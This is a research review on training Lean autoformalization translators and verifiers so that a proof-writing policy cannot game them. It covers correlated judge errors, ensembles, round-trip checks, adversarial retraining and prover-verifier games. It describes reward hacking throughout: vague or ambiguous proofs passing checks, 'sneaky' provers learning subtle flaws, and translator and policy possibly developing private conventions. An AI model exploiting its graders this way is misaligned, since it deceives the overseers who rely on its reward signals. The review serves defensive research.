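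Zhang and colleagues used two models to judge Lean translations of mathematics. GPT-5.2 approved 1,326 translations, and the second judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, approved 1,309 of those, removing only 1.3%. This high agreement is partly expected, because most of the approved translations were correct. A smaller sample gives better evidence of whether the judges miss the same errors. Of 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved, Gemini rejected two, and an expert found three errors among the 70 that both judges had accepted. Even if both rejections were right, Gemini caught only two of the five errors that GPT-5.2 had approved. Five errors are very few, but this is a direct observation of two companies' models missing the same mistakes in Lean code.

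A third judge would probably have rejected some correct translations. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 11 of the 131 translations by the researchers' agent that the two judges had accepted. If the error rate the expert found holds for those 131, only about six were wrong, so at least about five of the rejections were mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more on their errors. If this also holds for translators, a designer who combines the best ones would be combining those most likely to share errors.

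Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. With an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors, the panel was worth

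9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The people also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may reflect real ambiguity. That is a weak reassurance here, because ambiguous prose is one of the routes to an undeserved proof.

### Ensembles of reward models and proof graders

The evidence on optimizing a model against several checks comes from reward models and language-model judges, not from translators. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate human disagreement. One of their rules gives each answer the lowest of the five scores, which for pass-or-fail rewards means requiring every check to pass.

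This rule prevented over-optimization when the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers and kept the best-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the rule reduced over-optimization, and adding a small divergence penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization took a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. It compared ensembles of reward models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles of reward models pretrained separately. On a summarization task, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. If translators behave similarly,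 using several translators fine-tuned from one base model would help little.

Some exploits fooled every member of an ensemble, even when the members were pretrained separately. When the researchers trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from the 8% found in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is useful near the cases they were trained on, but that optimization can carry the policy far from those cases, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Translators trained on textbook prose might likewise meet kinds of writing that none of them has seen.

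The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Random mislabelling causes errors that differ between models, and an ensemble removes those. In the second study, some of the errors came from habits that all the models learned from the same preferences, which an ensemble does not remove.

More recent work makes this precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if J judges have errors of variance σ² with average correlation ρ, their average score has an error variance of

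σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, this falls towards ρσ² but not below it, much as the formula for translators falls towards c. They also prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the judges' scores alone, because adding some amount to a text's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Similarly, when three translators agree, their outputs look the same whether the text is right or all three have repaired it. Telling these cases apart requires an outside check, such as a person reading a sample of accepted proofs.

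In Afrin and Shihab's test on school word problems, five judges picked a correct answer from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result is narrow. Afrin and Shihab say their mathematical guarantees cover a limited search over candidate answers and do not extend to a policy that trains against the judges.

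*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university mathematics, includes the closest test of unanimity on written proofs. A trained model judges whether a proof in ordinary language is valid, without using Lean. The researchers run the model eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs approve. The table compares their results on 94 proofs with the results expected if the runs' errors were independent.

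| | One run | All eight, if independent | All eight, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | below 0.001% | 15.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

In the formula, c is about 15%, so roughly two thirds of one run's false acceptances are errors that all eight runs make. This overlap also explains why requiring unanimity lost so few valid proofs. Eight runs of one network share more errors than a panel of eight different translators would, so 15% isn't an estimate of c for such a panel.

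Of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in this benchmark, 88% had either faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, or structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. The figure for a smaller model was 84%. Vague prose produces the same kinds of fault.

### Translating the Lean back into English

A second translator does the same task as the first and may fail in the same way. Round-trip checking gives a model a different task, translating the Lean code back into English for comparison with the original. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the model that writes the English sees only the Lean code. A judge then decides whether the English version implies the textbook statement and whether the textbook statement implies the English version. The judge accepts a version that is stronger than the original and rejects one that does not imply it. This rule also suits a reward,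 because weakened statements are the ones that let wrong text earn a reward.

The model that translates the formal code back into English must not see the original requirement. *claimcheck* (2026) tested this by comparing written requirements with formal specifications in Lean and three similar languages. When the translating model could see the requirement, average recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points and recall on mismatched specifications fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, apparently because the model described what the code should have specified. Average recall also fell, by 2.8 to 6.0 points, when the judge read the formal code directly without an English version.

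Another version also translates the English back into formal code and tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using an automatic solver instead of Lean. A separate language model judged whether each rule's English version had drifted from the original. It flagged 28.7% of the rules that failed the equivalence test and 16.2% of those that passed, so passing is some evidence of faithfulness, but many of the rules that passed are still suspect.

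The researchers acknowledge that the test can't detect an error that affects both translations in the same way, and a dropped condition is likely to do that. In the candy problem from an earlier section, the translator kept only the requirement that the answer divide 12. An accurate English translation of that Lean statement would say that the number of children divides 12, and translating it back would give the same Lean statement. The two formal versions would match, although "each child gets 4" is missing from both. Comparing the English version with the original problem would expose the omission, so a reward loop should include that comparison.

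Even that comparison can miss errors. In LeanSide, Guo and colleagues found three cases in which the system made errors both in writing the Lean and in translating it back into English. Translating back into English can also hide Lean's conventions. The policy's false claim about natural numbers, "Let x : ℕ. Then x^2 - 6*x + 11 ≥ 11", becomes a Lean statement that is true only because subtraction stops at zero. A model translating that statement back into English would probably write the policy's sentence again, and a judge would find that the two match.

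Gaps in a proof are even harder to handle. If the policy writes "by a standard argument" and the Lean proof is a single call to an automated tactic, a fair English version of the Lean proof is "this follows by algebra". A lenient judge could treat the two phrases as equivalent. A judge that required every step to match would also reject many correct proofs, because translators often compress several written steps into one tactic.

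## Training the translator against the policy

Even if several frozen translators must agree, training still pushes the policy towards the misreadings they share. The remaining option is to keep changing the translator during training, so that wording that earns undeserved reward at one stage stops earning it at the next. No published study appears to have done this with a Lean translator and a policy that writes mathematics in English. The closest experiments trained reward models or proof judges that read ordinary text, so their results apply to Lean translators only by analogy.

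### The alternating algorithm

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the translator and train the policy for a while.
2. Collect the texts that earned a reward and find the wrong ones.
3. Retrain the translator so that its Lean code for those texts contains their errors and gaps, which Lean will then reject.
4. Freeze the new translator and start again.

Extending the earlier invented example shows why the steps have to repeat. On a problem the policy can't solve, the pipeline accepts 20% of vague wrong proofs and 2% of precise ones. The extended example adds ambiguous wrong proofs, which make up 2% of the untrained policy's attempts and pass 15% of the time. The table applies the tilted-policy formula at β = 0.05. It assumes that each retraining lowers the acceptance rate of one style to 2% and changes nothing else, and that the policy restarts from its original weights every round.

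| Policy | Vague | Ambiguous | Precise | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 93% | 3.2% |
| Trained against the original translator | 60% | 9% | 31% | 14.0% |
| After the translator learns to handle vague proofs | 4% | 22% | 74% | 4.8% |
| After it also learns to handle ambiguous proofs | 5% | 2% | 93% | 2.0% |

Ambiguous proofs stay at 9% in the first round because vague proofs earn more reward. They become the main exploit only after the first retraining, so a designer who stopped there would miss them.

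The translator can be retrained in two ways. One is to show it each wrong text next to a faithful Lean version, which someone has to write. The other is to reward it whenever Lean's result matches a label of "right" or "wrong". This needs only the label, but the translator can earn the reward by writing any unprovable statement when a text looks suspicious. The translator would then be judging the text itself and Lean's check would add nothing, so the reward also needs a consistency check.

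A designer could also change the translator's instructions and leave its weights alone. Hirtz and colleagues give the translating model a critique of its translation along with Lean's error messages. Within four attempts, 73.3% of competition problems got a translation that compiled and passed an outside judge, against 42.0% for a specially trained translator. When a problem asked for a value, single-pass translators, which get no such feedback, guessed one and wrote it into the statement in 70.9% of cases, against 2.7% for the full system. In a reward loop, a guess like that could replace the policy's wrong answer with a right one. A designer could add descriptions of newly found exploits to the critic's instructions, though nobody seems to have tried this.

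### Who knows which accepted texts are wrong

Step 2 is the hard one. If a program could reliably tell which accepted proofs are wrong, it could set the reward itself and nobody would need the translator. The algorithm makes sense only when wrong proofs can be identified in some texts, but the check takes too many resources or is too narrow to use on all of them.

The most direct source is a human audit. In the invented mix of problems from the previous section, 4.6% of accepted proofs were wrong before training and 18.7% afterwards. To find 1,000 wrong proofs, experts would have to read about 21,700 accepted proofs at the lower rate and about 5,300 at the higher. For comparison, Kong and colleagues trained their proof judge on roughly 2,000 expert annotations. Human experts also make substantial errors of meaning in this work, according to the ConsistencyCheck benchmark, which Tan cites.

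Problems with known answers take much less work to check, but they reveal only the texts whose final answer is wrong. For theorems, the counterpart would be a statement known to be false, since any accepted proof of it must be an exploit. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) makes such statements by removing one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems, which gives 18,262 candidates. Some remain true because the removed hypothesis was redundant, so a model must supply a counterexample that a program confirms.

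Mixing false theorems like these into the policy's training problems would label some exploits automatically. It would catch a translator that restores the missing hypothesis, but not a vague proof of a true theorem. It also works only when the translator writes the theorem's statement.

Disagreement between translators labels texts with no extra work but misses the misreadings they share. The remaining option is to plant errors in correct proofs. This is useful because, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out, reference solutions supply good correct proofs but not the wrong ones a judge must also see. To train a translator, one would make the same change in the English and in its Lean counterpart, which gives a faithful translation of a wrong text with little effort. *FormalRx* changes only the Lean side, and produced 52,521 mismatched pairs from 17,825 good ones. Those pairs suit a consistency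 checker but would teach a translator to mistranslate.

### Whether planted errors resemble a policy's own

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can tell correct Lean proofs from damaged ones. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the damaged proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs of a correct and a damaged proof for each.

| Method | Starting material | What the wrong proof contains |
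|---|---|---|
| Single-point change | A correct Lean proof | One small edit, such as swapping two hypotheses |
| Added justification | A prover's failed attempt | Comments that defend the flawed steps |
| Python answer | The problem in English | Python code where a Lean proof belongs |
| Forced mistake | The formal statement | An error typical of provers, such as a misapplied lemma |
| Verbose proof | The formal statement | A long, sophisticated-looking argument that fails |

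Claude Opus 4.5 was also the best judge. It scored the correct proof higher in 70.1% of pairs. When it compared the two proofs directly, it chose the correct one in both orders in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for independent guesses. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, succeeded in 13.7% and 9.4% of pairs, respectively. This suggests that skill at writing Lean doesn't bring skill at judging it, which is a reason not to expect a good translator to notice errors unaided. The low figures don't mean that the model preferred wrong proofs, because ties counted as failures and a model that always prefers the first proof fails every direct comparison.

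These errors have a basic flaw as training material for a translator. Except for the Python answers, the researchers kept a wrong proof only if Lean rejected it, but the policy's exploits are wrong texts whose translations Lean accepts. The added justifications and verbose proofs come closest to these exploits because they test whether a model trusts confident explanation, and one could apply both methods to English proofs. None of the five kinds of error closely matches an ambiguous quantifier or a step justified only "by a standard argument".

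In *FormalRx*, training on planted errors raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at spotting mistranslations by 9.3 points on other planted errors, but by only 3.4 and 1.5 points on two collections of naturally occurring ones.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a much larger drop. They trained three small models to announce a mistake after seeing a planted error in a multiplication or a 4×4 Sudoku. The planted multiplication errors were realistic, since 10,000 samples per test case reproduced at least 95% of the models' natural errors exactly. But one model noticed 94% of planted Sudoku errors and 8% of natural ones, and another noticed 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of natural ones. In the best case, the rate fell from 100% to 78%. The researchers think natural errors depend on context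 in a way that planted ones don't. A translator might do better, because it would be reading another model's mistakes instead of continuing its own reasoning.

Collecting real mistakes avoids this problem but makes the labels less reliable. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gathered 4,264 wrong proofs that a model wrote while trying to write correct ones. The most common first error was an unjustified assumption, which is close to vague prose. But when another model checked 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be sound. Training a translator on labels like these would teach it to find errors in correct text. The model that wrote the proofs also wasn't being rewarded for getting them past a translator. The most realistic exploits would come from the policy during training, but its accepted texts have no labels.

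### An attacker for reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran a version of the algorithm in which a reward model takes the translator's place. They didn't wait for an ordinary policy to drift into exploits but trained a separate attacker to find them. The attacker's reward was

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as long as the target model's score R₁ for answer y to prompt x was above the starting policy's average. R₂ is the score from another reward model, and the researchers tried λ between 8 and 12. The attacker therefore looked for answers that the target liked and the other model strongly disliked. No person had to label them.

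Four human annotators then checked whether the answer the target preferred was actually worse. The table compares the attacker with a policy trained against the target for three times the useful number of steps.

| Target reward model | Attacker succeeds | Over-trained policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

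The exploits were strange and differed between models. One model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave higher rewards to answers without punctuation. An exploit that worked on one model seldom worked on another.

Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 attacks with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answers as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same kind of attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although in a simulated test the best quality they reached rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

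The method worked because it looked for extreme disagreement. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers. A Lean version could look for texts that one translator nearly always turns into a proof and another never does. It would probably fix one translator's quirks but miss vague proofs, since those can pass with any translator. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an answer that every reward model overrates.

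### Sneaky provers and small verifiers

In a prover–verifier game, one model learns to write solutions and another learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran this game in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. One prover played two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each round, a new verifier trained on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions from all the rounds so far, and then the prover trained against it.

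In later rounds, a sneaky prover generally needed more training to find an exploit. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood every attack of 8,000 steps after the first round, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth. A verifier the same size as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. If so, using the same base model for policy and translator would be unwise.

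A variant called iterative goodharting is the closest published method to the algorithm above. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. It trained until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The next verifier then trained on solutions sampled throughout this collapse in accuracy, labelled right or wrong using only the known answers. The collapse generally came later in each new round. Some medium-sized verifiers eventually went 8,000 steps without one, though the collapse returned along the way for one size of verifier.

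The sneaky solutions also became subtler, going from several obvious mistakes to a single small flaw in otherwise sound work. In one published example, the flaw is a wrong translation of the problem's words into equations. In a pilot study whose design the researchers consider faulty, people with limited time became worse at spotting the flaws. If the same happened with proofs, human audits would become less reliable as the remaining exploits became harder to find.

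Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used a model they call a translator, which rewrites a fixed solver's solutions in English, not Lean, so that a small verifier can check them. After two rounds, 99.8% of the rewritten solutions kept the solver's answer. Accuracy was then 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game.

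One feature of their reward would suit a Lean translator. When the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making the rewritten solution more convincing than average, so it gains nothing by improving a bad argument. But their faithfulness test compares only final answers, so a rewrite that silently repaired the reasoning and kept the answer would pass.

A simpler test measures how often deception works before any training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to hard science questions, with a smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when the prompt also described the verifier as smaller and asked for a convincing defence. An attacker trained to deceive would start from rates like these and raise them.

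### Alternating a verifier and a proof writer

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues alternated between training a verifier and training a proof generator on whole written proofs. They first trained the verifier to match experts' scores, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. They then trained the generator on the verifier's scores and used its new proofs to train the next verifier.

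A verifier rewarded only for scoring proofs accurately could give a flawed proof the right low score while citing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as the meta-verifier measured it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

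A translator trained only on verdicts can exploit the same loophole by writing unrelated, unprovable code to get a wrong proof rejected. The counterpart of meta-verification would be to check that Lean first fails at the step where the text goes wrong. This is fairly easy with step-level checking, but with whole-proof checking someone would have to match the failing part of the Lean code to a sentence.

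Shao and colleagues also gradually reduced the experts' role in labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and further samples voted on whether each reported fault was real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses gave it, or full marks if no analysis found a genuine fault. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

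Experts graded the finished system's best competition proofs and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. A generator that had mainly learned to exploit its verifier could not have done this. But Shao and colleagues don't report how often the verifier accepted wrong proofs in each iteration, so we can't tell how much exploitation occurred during training or how much the retraining removed. Automatic labelling can also teach the next verifier to accept flawed proofs, because a proof gets full marks if none of the current verifier's analyses mentions its flaws.

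### When both models gain from acceptance

If the translator also earns reward whenever Lean accepts its code, it might learn to translate "by routine estimates" as a call to Lean's strongest tactic, while the policy learns to write the phrase more often. The translator might also learn to translate an odd piece of notation as a hypothesis that the text never states. Someone reading the English could not tell what the phrase or the notation had come to mean.

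Existing methods for training translators reward acceptance. FormaRL rewards code that compiles and satisfies a judge. *AIProver* describes further training on a graded reward from Lean and a judge. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) rewards a translator when a model can turn its Lean back into English that resembles the original. These methods train on ordinary mathematics with no policy involved. Using one of them to train a translator alongside a policy would create the shared incentive. The cycle-consistency reward might not prevent it, because if the translator and the model that translates back had both learned a private code, the resulting English would still resemble the original.

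The usual safeguard is to give the two models opposed or independent rewards, so that the translator earns nothing merely because a proof is accepted. In both prover–verifier games, the verifier's training objective depends only on whether it judged the solution correctly. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee report no private conventions, which is expected because their verifiers could not gain from one. It also helps to restart the checking model's training each round and carry over only examples, as Kirchner and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues did. However, a laboratory is unlikely to discard its policy's progress every round, and Shao and colleagues kept theirs. They also merged proof writing and proof checking into one model between iterations, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

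### A translator that rejects too much

A translator that learns mainly from wrong texts can score well in training by making everything hard to prove. The same bias appears in learned judges such as AceMath-7B-RM, which Gupta and Joshi cite as accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were planted, so the judge could accept natural errors more often. Even on these figures, its Youden's index J is 0.59, about the same as for a judge that accepts every correct answer and 41% of wrong ones.

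A stricter translator can also bring exploitation back. In the earlier example, training favoured vague proofs at every penalty once the pipeline accepted 20% of them and only 10% of the long correct proofs. If retraining the translator halved both rates, training would still favour vague proofs.

The reply is to train on correct texts as well. Kong and colleagues saw that their mostly wrong training proofs could bias the judge towards rejection. They had models repair the wrong proofs with experts' suggestions, used stronger models to check the repairs, and added those that passed as positive examples. For a translator, such pairs would have a further benefit: the two versions share a style and differ mainly in the error, so the translator can't tell them apart by style. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built the balance into the reward for their proof judge. When a proof contains both sound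 and faulty steps, most of the reward is proportional to

(share of sound steps marked sound) × (share of faulty steps marked faulty)

so a judge that gives every step the same mark gets nothing from this part. Neither paper tested its remedy against a policy in training.

### Forgetting earlier exploits

Retraining the translator on the latest exploits can undo what it learned in earlier rounds, and the policy may then return to its old wording. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping old examples in the training data. Kirchner and colleagues gave every past round an equal share of the verifier's training data, while Kim and Lee gave each round twice the weight of the one before. After five rounds, the first would have a 20% share under equal weighting and about 3% under doubling.

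The evidence that this works is indirect. Robustness mostly grew in experiments that kept old examples, but none included a comparison run without them. Keeping them also didn't guarantee steady progress. With one of Kirchner and colleagues' reward formulas, the sneaky prover found exploits faster in the third round than in the first, and didn't slow down again until the fifth. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had drifted into different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize the style rather than the mistake. A translator trained on planted errors could do the same if the planted texts all looked alike.

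A designer can also test the pipeline directly. They can store every confirmed exploit and run them all through the pipeline after each retraining, along with a matching set of correct proofs. This takes little work because Lean accepts or rejects each one, so nobody has to reread the proofs.
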